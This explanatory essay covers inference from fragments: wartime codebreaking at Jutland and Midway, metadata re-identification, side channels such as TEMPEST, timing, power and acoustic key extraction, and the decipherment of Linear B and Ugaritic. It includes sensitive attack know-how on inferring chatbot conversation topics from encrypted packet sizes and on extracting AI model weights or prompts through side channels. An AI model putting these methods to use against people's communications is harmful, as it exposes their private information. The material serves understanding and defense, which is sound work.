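In May 1916 Room 40, the codebreaking section of the British Admiralty, had good reason to think the German fleet was about to sail. Eighteen submarines had put to sea and none had gone to the trade routes, according to Naval Gazing's *Codebreaking and Jutland* (2022). On the afternoon of 30 May the German commander, Reinhard Scheer, sent a signal that referred to secret written orders for the next day. Room 40 had no copy of the orders, but the Admiralty sent the British fleet to sea that evening. The fleet got under way about four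 hours before the Germans, according to the Naval War College's *Jutland Messages* (1932).

In harbour, Scheer's flagship used the call sign DK. When he sailed, he transferred DK to the radio station at Wilhelmshaven and used another, so that British direction finders would keep placing DK in port. Room 40's analysts knew this. Around noon on 31 May, Thomas Jackson, the Admiralty's director of operations, asked them where the direction finders placed DK, and they correctly answered Wilhelmshaven. According to the Military Intelligence Museum's *1916*, Jackson didn't say why he wanted to know, and the analysts didn't tell him that Scheer transferred the call sign when he sailed.

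The Admiralty then signalled to the British commander, John Jellicoe, that "Directionals place flagship in Jade at 11.10 am GMT". The Jade is the bay outside Wilhelmshaven. According to Jutland 1916's *Decryption and Intelligence*, the message reached him at 12:48, and he kept to an economical speed. At 2:20 that afternoon, one of his cruisers sighted German ships.

Jackson treated the bearing as strong evidence that Scheer was in port. But DK signals would have come from Wilhelmshaven whether Scheer was in port or at sea, so the likelihood ratio was 1, and the bearing should have left the Admiralty as confident as before that he had sailed. There was also evidence that he had sailed. The Admiralty's signal suggested that the Germans were late because they couldn't carry out air reconnaissance, but the Naval War College lists five German airships that reported their take-offs by radio between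 11:49 and 12:46.

Captain Kraschutzki, a former German wireless officer, disputed part of this account. According to a 1928 newspaper report, Papers Past's *Jutland Battle*, he claimed that the Germans had never changed their call signs before that sortie. If he was right, Room 40 could not have known of the habit. Its analysts had intercepted the order that moved DK, but they didn't break the key until the next afternoon. Naval Gazing's version draws on Patrick Beesly's history of Room 40 and is probably more reliable.

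The slow approach left the British with less daylight, and Jellicoe lost confidence in what the Admiralty told him. That night Room 40 decrypted Scheer's request for air reconnaissance at Horns Reef, off the Danish coast, which revealed his route home. The operations staff never sent it on. Jutland 1916 quotes Beesly's count that they forwarded only three of sixteen useful decrypts. When Jellicoe did receive the German fleet's course, he relied on his own judgement instead, and Scheer escaped.

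### The water shortage at Midway

Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, American codebreakers could read only 10 to 15 percent of JN-25, the Japanese navy's main code, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Information Warfare Then and Now*. They had learned much of what they knew from call signs, bearings and the volume of traffic. By May 1942 they could read enough to know that Japan was planning a large attack on a place it called AF, but analysts had to persuade sceptical superiors of what AF meant.

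Analysts in the Philippines first linked the Japanese label AF with Midway, an American island base in the Pacific, on 13 March. Analysts in Hawaii agreed, as did those in Melbourne in April, because Japanese labels starting with A stood for American places. But Parker recounts in *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway* that in mid-May some officers in Washington thought AF might be Samoa, Hawaii or the US West Coast.

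Jasper Holmes, an analyst in Hawaii, knew about Midway's water supply from his time at the University of Hawaii. He also knew that an undersea cable to the island still worked and that the Japanese could not listen to it. He proposed using the cable to tell the base to report a breakdown of its water plant in an unenciphered radio message. On 22 May Melbourne published a decrypted Japanese report that AF's air unit had "only enough water for two weeks".

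A Japanese listening post would quite probably report that AF was short of water if AF was Midway, but such a report would have been an extraordinary coincidence if AF was Samoa. The analysts had designed a test whose result would be very unlikely under every rival theory, whereas Jackson's question about DK would have had the same answer under both of his theories. The test also depended on the Japanese not wondering why a base would announce such a weakness in plain English.

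Station HYPO's *How Codebreakers Helped Secure U.S. Victory in the Battle of Midway* (2025) reports that the historian Craig Symonds thinks Joseph Rochefort, who led the Hawaii codebreakers, already knew the target and wanted to convince Washington. The dates support Symonds, though popular accounts often say the Americans used the trick to discover the target. Parker found no trace of the instruction in the fleet's files, which once cast some doubt on whether the Americans had planned the episode at all. After he published that, Donald Showers, a retired admiral who had sat at the next desk, wrote to him with an account of the conversation.

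### Phone records

Phone companies keep much the same information as a wartime log, including which numbers called each other, when and for how long. Supporters of mass surveillance often argue that collecting such metadata is less invasive than listening to calls, but *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* describes this argument as at least partly flawed.

Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University tested the argument in *Evaluating the Privacy Properties of Telephone Metadata* (2016). They recruited 823 volunteers, who installed an Android app that copied the records of their calls and texts but not their content. Using public directories and social networks, the researchers automatically matched about a third of a large sample of the phone numbers to a name or business. The businesses often revealed something about the volunteers who had contact with them.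 One volunteer had calls with a cardiology practice, a medical laboratory, a pharmacy and a hotline for a heart monitor, and the researchers confirmed from other sources that the volunteer had a heart condition. They confirmed only a few such inferences, so the study shows that phone records can reveal an illness but not how often such guesses are wrong.

Mobile networks also record roughly where each phone is. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and three colleagues studied 15 months of these records for 1.5 million people. Each entry gave the hour and the nearest antenna. They picked entries at random from one person's record and counted how many people's records contained all of them. Four entries were enough to single out 95 percent of people.

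The arithmetic makes this less surprising. Singling out one person among 1.5 million takes about 20.5 bits of information. Four independent points would single out 95 percent of people if each point matched only about one person in 75. Usually a much smaller share of people is near a given antenna at a given hour, although home and work locations are closely linked and so narrow the search less than two independent points would.

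Later studies found lower but still high figures in some data. In phone records from Shenzhen, China, four points singled out nearly 75 percent of people, and further points raised this only to about 80 percent, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*. These figures cover only frequent callers, who were 37 percent of the city's users. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* addressed the objection that people are harder to find in a bigger crowd. Singling out one person among 20 million takes less than four bits more information than among 1.5 million. The researchers varied the assumptions of their statistical model in 63 ways, and in every version four points singled out at least 43 percent of 20 million people.

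To put a name to a record that has been singled out, someone has to know from another source where a person was at four particular times. Outsiders have often had such knowledge. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* recounts that after New York released badly anonymised taxi records, people could track celebrities' journeys using paparazzi photographs that showed the cabs' identity numbers. The publishers of *YJMob100K*, a set of Japanese phone locations, rounded places to 500-metre squares and times to half-hours. They also concealed the city and the dates, which probably protects people more than the rounding does, because an attacker who knows where someone was on a certain Tuesday can't easily tell which rows to check.

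### Packet sizes and chatbots

Web encryption hides the text of a page but generally not its length. A browser fetches a page as a series of files, and their sizes and order form a pattern that an eavesdropper can record in advance and recognise later. The sizes and timing of data packets are a side channel, as a device's power use or sound can be. *PersonaFingerprint* (2026) found that packet sizes and timing alone can also reveal how a person browses, although the study used AI-driven browsers in place of people.

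Chatbots are especially exposed because they usually send a reply while they are still writing it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If encryption and addressing add 100 bytes to each packet, an eavesdropper who sees packets of 103, 107, 104, 102 and 107 bytes knows that the tokens have 3, 7, 4, 2 and 7 characters. If each token after the first includes the space before it, both "You should see a doctor" and "You cannot ask a lawyer" fit. As with a short cipher, five lengths allow many readings, but a long reply allows fewer, and chatbots' stock phrases serve as cribs. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that Weiss and colleagues reconstructed 27 percent of replies from token lengths and inferred the topic of 53 percent.

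Sending several tokens in each packet hides their individual lengths, but *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that the topic can still leak. The researchers trained a program to distinguish 100 wordings of a question about whether money laundering is legal from about 12,000 unrelated questions, using only packet sizes and timing. Similar questions tend to get replies of similar length and rhythm, so the program could learn the pattern without recovering any of the text. Across 28 chatbot models, it often scored above 98 percent on a measure that combines how many of the money laundering conversations it finds with how often its alarms are right.

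An eavesdropper on a real network would have to find a few such conversations among many others. McDonald and Bar Or considered one target conversation for every 10,000 others. They reported that, for many models, the program would find 5 to 20 percent of the targets with no false alarms. That claim is demanding because, if the program finds 10 percent of the targets, a false-alarm rate of just one in 100,000 would make half its alarms wrong. A background of 12,000 questions is too small to measure so low a rate. The attacker also had to train on the same model and topic beforehand, and people on a real network would ask more varied questions.

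Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) lists who could collect the packets, including an internet provider under government orders and someone on the same Wi-Fi. McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences, and none gave complete protection. CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side-channel on encrypted LLM traffic* reports that randomly padding packets lowered the attack's score by only about 4.5 points, sending tokens in batches worked well for some models but barely helped GPT-4o-mini, and sending fake packets helped but used up to three times as much bandwidth. OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI have introduced countermeasures, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Uncovers Whisper Leak Attack* (2025), while models from Google and Amazon were more resistant from the start, probably because they already sent tokens in batches.

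Researchers have since tried to infer other things from the same kind of data. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) collected 60,000 conversations with chatbots and 2,838 runs in which several AI agents worked together. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports that in a large benchmark of this type, attacks identified the model behind the traffic with 97.7 percent accuracy, averaged over the models, and that even one agent's traffic could reveal the group's task. It also notes that an eavesdropper needs a place on the network path and a separately trained program for each agent and provider, and gets only a probable answer.

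Records with much less detail reveal less. Some services send hard questions to an expensive model and easy ones to a cheap model, so an itemised bill shows which questions were hard. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) tested whether this information could identify people who often asked about medical matters. After 20 questions from each person, the number of expensive answers ranked one of these people above another user 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This fell short of the 75 percent threshold the researchers had set before the test. They called the result exploratory because their method of labelling questions as medical had failed its own check.

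### The record

| | Scheer's flagship, 1916 | The meaning of AF, 1942 | Chatbot topics, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment | A bearing on the call sign DK | A two-letter label in partly read messages | Sizes and timing of encrypted packets |
| Background knowledge | Scheer's habit of leaving DK ashore, which Jackson didn't know | The pattern of Japanese place labels; Midway's water supply; the undersea cable | Recorded replies from the same model to similar questions |
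| Labour or computing | Direction-finding stations and one question | Months of codebreaking, then one false message | About 20,000 recorded replies for each model, and a trained classifier |
| Check | British ships met the German fleet | A Japanese report that AF was short of water | Held-out conversations whose topics the researchers knew |

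## How do physical emissions give away secret keys?

Encryption doesn't hide packet sizes, so they reveal something about an encrypted conversation. The time the encrypting machine takes, the power it draws, and the radio waves and sound it gives off can also vary with the secrets inside it.

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy protected their most important teleprinter links with one-time tapes, a teleprinter version of the unbreakable one-time pad. A Bell Telephone device, the 131-B2 mixer, combined each message with its tape. In 1943 a researcher testing one noticed that a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory each time the machine stepped. He examined the spikes and found that he could read the message from them. Schneier (2009), in *The Discovery of TEMPEST*, attributes the story to *TEMPEST*, a declassified history that Jeffrey Friedman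 wrote for the National Security Agency in 1972.

The Army's Signal Corps doubted that an enemy could do this in practice, so Bell engineers moved into a building in New York about 80 feet from a Signal Corps cipher centre and recorded signals for an hour. Three or four hours later, they had about 75 percent of the text. They recommended shielding the mixer, filtering its cables and masking the spikes with other signals. But a shielded mixer overheated and was hard to maintain, so the Signal Corps told commanders to control the ground around their cipher centres instead. After the war people forgot the problem, until the CIA rediscovered it in 1951 when it read plaintext a quarter of a mile along a signal line.

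Engineers found the spikes hard to remove. Each teleprinter letter had five signals, which produced five small spikes. By 1955 engineers had made all five relays operate at once, leaving a single spike. But its size changed with the letter, so analysts could still read it quickly. Microphones in the same room could also pick up enough machine noise to reveal the text. Soundproofing tiles helped the eavesdropper by reducing echoes.

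### Time as evidence

The Bell engineers could read the message directly from the spikes, but recovering a key usually takes more reasoning. To decrypt a message with RSA, a widely used cipher, a computer raises the encrypted message to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a public number. The usual shortcut works through the secret power one bit at a time. For each bit, the computer squares a running result, and if the bit is 1, it also multiplies the result by the encrypted message.

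The extra multiplications take time, so the total time depends on how many of the bits are 1. In 1996 Kocher showed, in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, that the total time can reveal every bit, because a multiplication takes slightly longer with some numbers than with others.

Suppose an attacker knows the first ten bits of the key and has timed the computer on many known messages. For each message, the attacker can calculate the running result after ten bits and work out whether the next multiplication would be slow. If the computer took longer on the messages where it would be slow, it did the multiplication and the eleventh bit is 1. If it took no longer, the bit is 0. The attacker can then reuse the same timings to find the twelfth bit.

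On Kocher's 120-MHz computer, one multiplication took about 1,168 microseconds and typically varied by 12, while the whole calculation took about 420,000 microseconds and typically varied by 235. Each multiplication added little to the variation in the total, but with 250 timings Kocher could tell a right guess from a wrong one about 88 percent of the time. An attacker can also detect a mistake, because later predictions stop matching the timings after a wrong bit. The program handled its 256-bit secret two bits at a time, so the attacker had to consider four values at each of 128 places. That makes 512 candidates, compared with 2²⁵⁶ for guessing the whole secret at once.

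### Averaging away the noise

Three years later, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun applied similar reasoning to power use in *Differential Power Analysis*. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) explains that a circuit's power use varies with the activity of its transistors. Power use therefore depends partly on the data the circuit is processing.

Their main example was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which has a 56-bit key. In the last stage of the cipher, the chip looks up values in eight tables, and each lookup depends on only six bits of the key. The analyst records the chip's power use during many encryptions, keeps the ciphertexts, and guesses six key bits. The analyst uses that guess and each ciphertext to calculate whether a particular bit inside the chip was 0 or 1, then sorts the recordings, called traces, into two groups by the predicted bit,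 averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other.

If the guess is wrong, the sorting is practically random and the two averages are nearly the same. If the guess is right, the difference between the averages spikes at the moment when the chip handled that bit.

The effect of one bit can be far smaller than the noise. Suppose that a 1 raises the power reading by a hundredth of the typical noise and a 0 lowers it by the same amount. Nobody could see this in one trace. But if 160,000 traces are sorted by the bit's value into two piles of about 80,000, the noise in the difference between the piles' averages is only 1/200 of the noise in one trace. The bit makes the averages differ by 1/50 of the noise in one trace, which is four times the noise that remains.

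Chance would produce a spike that high about once in 30,000 tries. With 64 guesses to test, such a spike is convincing if the analyst knows when the chip handled the bit. But a trace can have 5,000 points, and testing every guess at every point takes 320,000 comparisons, which would produce about ten false spikes as tall as the real one. Raising the number of traces to 250,000 cuts the expected number of false spikes to about 0.1. Each table lookup also produces four bits, so the analyst can check a guess against all four.

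Shannon's formula for noisy channels limits each of these traces to about 0.00007 bits of information about the key, so the analyst has to combine many of them. The 160,000 traces together supply at most about 11 bits, and choosing among 64 guesses takes six bits.

### One piece of the key at a time

The analyst tests 64 guesses for each of eight tables, 512 in total, to find 48 bits of the DES key. The analyst can then find the other eight bits by trying 256 possibilities. Trying every DES key would take up to 72 million billion attempts.

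The saving is much greater for AES. *Kraken* (2026), a study of attacks on graphics chips, notes that the output of an AES table lookup depends on one byte of the key and one byte of the input. A byte has 256 possible values and the shortest AES key has 16 bytes, so an analyst who works out the key one byte at a time has 4,096 guesses to test instead of 2¹²⁸ whole keys.

AES mixes the key and the message thoroughly, as Shannon advised, but the chip does this in steps, and in the earliest ones each key byte has been combined with only one byte of the message. Measurements taken during those steps let the analyst solve for each key byte separately, just as Turing solved the Vigenère cipher column by column. The attack relies on evidence that the cipher's designers assumed nobody would see, not on a weakness in the mathematics of AES.

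### The sound of a laptop

Genkin, Shamir and Tromer recovered a 4096-bit RSA key from the sound of a laptop in about an hour, as they reported in *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis* (2014). Components that regulate the processor's power supply vibrate, and their faint whine changes with the processor's workload. An ordinary microphone picks up at most about 20,000 vibrations a second, while the processor carries out billions of operations, so no single operation is audible.

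The researchers got around this by choosing the messages that the laptop decrypted. RSA's public number is the product of two secret primes, and the researchers worked out one of them bit by bit. They designed each message so that the next unknown bit determined whether certain numbers in the calculation were mostly zeros. The decryption program, GnuPG, skipped multiplications by zero and repeated the affected step about 129,000 times for each message, so the difference in sound lasted for hundreds of milliseconds. The researchers needed only the first half of the prime's 2,048 bits, because a known mathematical method supplies the rest.

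The attack worked only if the laptop decrypted messages that the attacker had written, which a popular e-mail plug-in did automatically if the user's passphrase was stored. The laptop also had to run a version of GnuPG from a particular series. Some laptops, especially older ones, gave much clearer signals than others. A phone could pick up the signal from 30 centimetres, and a microphone with a parabolic reflector could do so from four metres. The researchers reached ten metres only when a person helped to process the signal. GnuPG's developers released a fix at the same time as the researchers first published the attack.

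Before this, few experts took the threat seriously. Genkin and colleagues quote a 2011 survey in which Kocher and his co-authors wrote that the quality of acoustic measurements was "likely to be low". Genkin's team adds on its website that a similar attack measures the electric potential of the laptop's case, which a suitably equipped attacker can do by touching it with a bare hand.

### A bag of crisps as a microphone

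Sound also makes nearby objects vibrate. In *The Visual Microphone*, Davis, Rubinstein and colleagues (2014) filmed such objects with a high-speed camera and reconstructed the sound from the silent video. In their best-known experiment, they filmed a bag of crisps through soundproof glass, from 15 feet away according to MIT News, while a person near the bag recited "Mary had a little lamb". The recovered speech was noisy but understandable.

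The bag's image moved by only a hundredth to a thousandth of a pixel. The researchers measured this by averaging the movement over the whole image, much as a power analyst averages traces. Averaging over the 192,000 pixels of a 400 by 480 image could reduce the noise by a factor of about 440 if the noise were independent from pixel to pixel.

Most of the tests used loud sounds, from the level of an actor's stage voice to that of a jet engine 100 metres away, and the camera was usually within two metres. Light objects such as foil and crisp bags worked well, but a brick yielded almost no sound. On a 0-to-1 scale of intelligibility, six spoken sentences scored between 0.59 and 0.77, about the same as with a laser instrument that measured the bag's vibrations. These scores come from comparing the recovered sound with the original recording, which an eavesdropper wouldn't have. Listeners who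 know the nursery rhyme can also make out its words more easily.

The camera normally has to take more frames per second than the sound has vibrations, so most tests used at least 2,200 frames a second. Many ordinary cameras can partly get around this limit because they record each frame row by row. A camera recording 720 rows at 60 frames a second takes 43,200 readings a second. Davis and colleagues recovered some speech this way from a bag of sweets near a loudspeaker. They doubt that the method would work on old silent films, which have low frame rates and poor image quality.

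### Practising on a copy

Kocher and colleagues wrote in 1999 that power analysis needs "little or no information" about how a product carries out its cipher. The analyst doesn't need a circuit diagram, because spikes in power use show when the chip handles each bit, but does need to know which cipher the chip uses and to see either the messages going in or the ciphertexts coming out. Other attacks need a more detailed model. According to *PermuteV* (2025), which proposes a processor designed to resist electromagnetic attacks on AI models, the attacker typically begins by modelling how the device behaves for each possible value of the secret.

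An attacker can prepare most thoroughly by getting a similar device, running it with known keys and recording the measurements each value produces. This "profiled" attack can succeed with far fewer measurements of the target. An early relative of the method, which Kocher and colleagues called template DPA, found DES keys from fewer than 15 traces on most smart cards.

Machine learning suits this kind of attack because a neural network can learn the patterns from the practice recordings. Researchers often use public collections of recordings, as *Machine Learning-Based AES Key Recovery via Side-Channel Analysis on the ASCAD Dataset* (2025) did. But even chips of the same model differ slightly, and moving the measuring probe changes the signal. In *Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position*, Bursztein, Gruber and colleagues (2026) trained one network on electromagnetic recordings from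 many probe positions. They then tested the approach across two independent laboratories, training on one's recordings and attacking the other's, which is closer to a real attack than training and testing on the same device.

Attackers also target AI models, where the valuable secret is the weights, the numbers a neural network learned in training. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, reports that power analysis can recover weights very accurately if the attacker has enough well-aligned traces. The attacker recovers a layer's weights one at a time, using the earlier ones to find the next. But a weight stored in 32 bits has about four billion possible values, compared with 256 for a key byte, and many earlier attacks recovered only an approximate value. *Guess My Weight* (2026) uses a profiled attack to seek the exact value of the first weight in a network's first layer. Large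 models have billions of weights, so copying a whole one this way would take enormous effort. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) instead targets the prompts and replies of language models that run on local devices.

AI systems can also look for new side channels. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, studied what an iPhone app with no special permissions could learn from system statistics. A language model read the operating system's documentation and proposed measurements that might reveal what the user was doing. A separate checking stage rejected measurements that didn't match the documentation, that an ordinary app couldn't make, or that revealed nothing useful. The method found 39 previously unreported ways to measure the phone's activity.

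With all the measurements combined, the attack identified which of 100 apps was open with 98.1 percent accuracy. Without the measurements known from earlier studies, accuracy was still 95 percent, so blocking only those would have made little difference. Most tests used older versions of the iPhone's software. On a recent version, accuracy was 82 percent in a much smaller test. The attack relies on software readings, and the study did not cover power use or electromagnetic emissions.

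### How to hide the work

Programmers can defend against timing attacks by writing constant-time code, which does the same work in the same time whatever the key is. Kocher warned that this is hard, because compilers and memory caches introduce variations that programmers don't expect. GnuPG's programmers had tried a partial measure, always doing the extra multiplication and discarding the result if the key bit was 0. This made the acoustic attack easier, because it doubled the number of multiplications and made their rhythm more regular.

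Random delays only make an attack slower. The number of measurements an attacker needs grows roughly with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, 1,000 timings are enough when the time varies by 10 milliseconds, and adding random delays that vary by a full second raises this to about 10 million. He recommended "blinding" instead. The computer multiplies each incoming message by a secret random number before using the key, then corrects the result. The attacker no longer knows which numbers the computer is multiplying, so can't predict which steps will be slow.

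Masking protects against power analysis in a similar way. The chip splits each sensitive value into two random-looking parts, differently each time. Either part alone is independent of the secret, like a letter enciphered with a one-time pad, so averaging traces at any single moment reveals nothing about the secret. In *DES and Differential Power Analysis* (1999), Goubin and Patarin described an early version, the "duplication" method, which they could prove secure in a restricted sense.

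An attacker can still combine the readings from the two moments when the chip handles the two parts, but this multiplies the noise. If each part's signal is a hundredth of the noise, the combined signal is about one ten-thousandth of the combined noise. By the same arithmetic as before, the attacker then needs about 1.6 billion traces instead of 160,000. Designers can make collecting that many impossible in practice by having the chip change its key after a limited number of uses.

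### The record

| | Bell mixer, 1940s | Laptop's RSA key, 2014 | Speech from a bag of crisps, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment | About an hour of electrical signals from 80 feet away | About an hour of sound during decryption | Silent high-speed video of tiny movements |
| Background knowledge | The mixer and the teleprinter code | GnuPG's code, the public key and messages chosen by the attacker | How an object's movement relates to sound |
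| Labour or computing | Three or four hours' analysis | Automatic signal processing, with human help at ten metres | Usually two to three hours of computing per video |
| Check | Readable text, which the Signal Corps could compare with its own messages | The recovered prime divides the public number exactly | An ordinary microphone beside the bag |

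## How are lost scripts deciphered from a few thousand signs?

People who try to read a lost script have only the texts that happened to survive, which scholars call the corpus. They can't ask for more, whereas an attacker who wants the key inside one chip can buy another of the same model and practise on it.

The difficulty depends on whether the script, the language or both are unknown. Scholars can read Etruscan aloud because the Etruscans adapted the Greek alphabet, but know only part of its vocabulary. When an unknown script records a known language, deciphering it is much like solving a substitution cipher. If both are unknown, the analyst can guess a word's sound but has no dictionary to check it against. Scholars working on Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Crete and mainland Greece, believed they faced this last case until weeks before the script was deciphered.

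### Before any meaning is known

The number of different signs shows roughly how a script works. Alphabets usually have 20 to 40 signs, scripts with a sign for each simple syllable have about 50 to 100, and scripts with signs for whole words have many hundreds. Linear B has about 90, apart from numerals and small pictures of goods, so its signs probably stood for syllables such as *pa* or *ti*.

A small corpus makes this count too low, for the same reason that a few captured tanks rarely include the last one built. The Phaistos Disc, a clay disc found in Crete in 1908, has 241 stamped signs of 45 different kinds. In 1965 the crystallographer Alan Mackay estimated the number of unseen kinds by dividing the square of 45 by 241 − 45, which gives about 10. The full set would then be about 55 signs, which again suggests that the signs stand for syllables.

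Word breaks also help identify vowels. Linear B scribes put a small stroke between words. In a script whose signs stand for syllables, a vowel needs its own sign mainly at the start of a word, because later vowels usually follow a consonant and share its sign. So a sign that is common at the start of words and rare elsewhere is probably a vowel.

### Kober's endings

Alice Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College, spent the 1940s comparing Linear B words on paper slips that she filed in cigarette cartons. She refused to guess at sounds. Instead she looked for words that shared a beginning and differed at the end, and found sets like these, written here with the numbers scholars now give the signs:

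```
first long form    second long form   short form
08-73-30-41-57     08-73-30-41-36     08-73-30-12
70-52-41-57        70-52-41-36        70-52-12
03-28-37-57        03-28-37-36        03-28-05
```

The first two words have sign 41 before the endings 57 and 36, and the third has 37. In the short forms, 12 replaces 41 and 05 replaces 37. Kober saw that this would happen if the stem of a word ended in a consonant. A stem ending in *s*, for instance, would need the sign for *si* before one ending and the sign for *so* before another. So 41 and 12 probably shared a consonant, as did 37 and 05. Since 41 and 37 came before the same endings, they probably shared a vowel, and so did 12 and 05. In 1948, two years before her death, she published a table that arranged ten signs by shared consonants and vowels, without saying what any of them sounded like.

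Michael Ventris, a British architect, extended her table to most of the script, with a row for each consonant and a column for each vowel. This grid greatly reduced the guessing. Sixty signs can be matched with sixty sounds in 60! ways, which is about 272 bits of uncertainty. If an analyst has correctly sorted the signs into 15 rows and five columns, only the row and column labels are unknown, and they can be assigned in 15! × 5! ways, or about 47 bits. Each sound that Ventris guessed would also fix the consonant of the other signs in its row and the vowel of those in its column, so a wrong guess would soon cause problems with other signs.

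### The towns of Crete

In early 1952 Ventris noticed that Kober's sets of words appeared on the tablets from Knossos in Crete but not on those from Pylos on the mainland, and he guessed that they were names of Cretan towns. He needed a few sounds to start with, and he took sign 08 to be *a* because it was so common at the start of words. Signs 06 and 37 looked like signs in a much later script from Cyprus that scholars could already read, so he borrowed the values of those signs, *na* and *ti*.

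In Ventris's grid, sign 30 shared a consonant with *na* and a vowel with *ti*, so it was *ni*. The word 08-73-30-12 then began with *a*, followed by an unknown consonant with *i*, then *ni*. This fitted Amnisos, the harbour of Knossos, which would be spelled *a-mi-ni-so*. Sign 12 was therefore *so*, and 70-52-12 became an unknown consonant with *o*, followed by *no-so*. This had to be Knossos, *ko-no-so*. Ventris had not guessed a value for sign 05, but it shared a consonant with *ti* and a vowel with *so*, which made it *to*. The word 03-28-05 therefore ended in *to*, as Phaistos (*pa-i-to*) should.

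The long forms became *ko-no-si-ja* and *ko-no-si-jo*, which look like the Greek adjectives for a woman and a man of Knossos. Ventris had expected a language related to Etruscan. On 1 June 1952 he sent colleagues a note, which he called a frivolous digression, asking whether the tablets were written in Greek. The Cambridge philologist John Chadwick soon joined him, and they found more and more Greek words.

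The scribes' spelling was ambiguous. They wrote *l* and *r* with the same signs and left out most consonants at the ends of syllables, so *pa-te* can be *pater* ("father") or *pantes* ("all"). The critic Douglas Young told a story about a college high table where the names of all the fellows, respelled by these rules, could be read as those of Greek gods. Palaima (2020) replies that Young identified neither the college nor the fellows, and that Young's own name, which becomes *do-u-ka-ra jo-u-ka*, matches no god. Still, a sceptic in 1952 could reasonably have asked for evidence that Ventris had not used to make his grid.

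In May 1953 the archaeologist Carl Blegen tested Michael Ventris's sound values for Linear B on a tablet he had dug up at Pylos the previous summer. The tablet listed vessels, each with a picture. Beside a picture of a three-legged cauldron he read *ti-ri-po-de*, "tripods". The words *qe-to-ro-we* ("four-eared"), *ti-ri-o-we* ("three-eared") and *a-no-we* ("earless") stood beside pots with four handles, three handles and none. If the values had been wrong, the chance of three given signs spelling *ti-ri-po* would have been about one in 200,000. Even if Blegen would have accepted a hundred other words for such a vessel, the chance of a match would have been about one in 2,000, and the matching handles make coincidence less likely still.

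Linear B's corpus now has more than 50,000 signs. Most of them come from lists because, on the conventional view summarised in *Closing the Gap* (Waal, 2024), scribes used the script only for palace accounts. The lists put words next to pictures and numbers.

### Ugaritic in about a year

In 1929 archaeologists at Ras Shamra on the Syrian coast found clay tablets in an unknown wedge-shaped script. It had only about 30 signs, so it was an alphabet. Its words were short, often just three letters, as expected of a Semitic language written without vowels, and Ras Shamra was in a region where Semitic languages were spoken.

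Charles Virolleaud, who published the Ugaritic tablets, noticed that the same group of signs appeared on some bronze axes and, after one extra sign, at the start of one tablet. He presumed that the axes bore their owner's title and that the tablet was a letter to that owner, so he read the extra sign as *l*, Semitic for "to". The German scholar Hans Bauer counted the signs that occurred as prefixes, as suffixes and alone. Semitic languages use only a few consonants in each role, so the counts left few candidates for each of these signs. He then looked for common words such as *mlk* ("king") and *bn* ("son"). Some of his values were wrong, and Édouard Dhorme in Jerusalem corrected several of them. By the end of 1930 the three had worked out most of the alphabet.

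The language, now called Ugaritic, was new to its decipherers, but it was close enough to Hebrew that correctly identifying a letter quickly produced recognisable words. In 1955, excavators found a tablet that independently confirmed the decipherment. On it, a scribe had written Ugaritic letters beside their Babylonian equivalents.

### Scripts with something missing

Marc Zender, a specialist in Maya writing at Tulane University, lists five things that decipherment depends on, according to Language Log's *Undeciphered writing systems* (2026): knowledge of the type of script, enough text, a language that scholars know or can reconstruct, some acquaintance with the culture, and a constraint such as a bilingual inscription. The constraint, or anchor, ties the unknown signs to something known, as Cretan place names did for Linear B and related languages did for Ugaritic. The best-known undeciphered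 scripts all lack at least one of these five things.

| Script | Surviving signs | Different signs | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear A (Crete) | About 7,500 | About 90 syllable signs | A known relative of the language |
| Phaistos Disc | 241 | 45 | A second text, and the language |
| Indus signs (Pakistan and India) | About 13,400 in a 1977 count | About 400 | Long texts, the language, and proof that the signs record speech |
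| Rongorongo (Easter Island) | About 15,000 | From about 50 to 600, depending on who counts | Knowledge of how the signs record words |

Having more text doesn't guarantee decipherment. Rongorongo has twice as many surviving signs as Linear A, and its language was almost certainly an older form of the Polynesian language that Easter Islanders still speak. But several of the two dozen surviving objects carry the same text, which leaves less distinct material to study, and the last people who might have been able to read it died after slave raids and epidemics in the 1860s. Scholars have identified one passage as a lunar calendar but can't read it aloud.

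Indus inscriptions average about five signs, and about a quarter of the different signs occur only once. A five-sign seal might hold a name, a title or a set of emblems, and nothing on it makes one of these more likely than the others. Language Log's *Archive for Decipherment* reports that an Indian state leader has offered a million-dollar prize for deciphering the script.

Linear Elamite, from what is now south-western Iran, survives in even less text than Linear A. National Geographic's *Decoding the lost scripts of the ancient world* describes the French archaeologist François Desset's work on it. Only about 40 inscriptions were known, but some were on silver vessels made for rulers whose names also appear in readable cuneiform, and scholars already knew something of the Elamite language. Many but not all specialists now accept his readings.

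### What can be read of Linear A

Linear A can be partly read. The people who devised Linear B took most of its signs from Linear A, and *Minoan Inscriptions on Libation Vessels* notes that applying Linear B's sound values to Linear A produces many words, presumably names, that also occur on Linear B tablets. Linear A tablets from Hagia Triada, a short walk from Phaistos, include *pa-i-to*, which resembles the name Phaistos. That would be an unlikely coincidence if the sound values were badly wrong.

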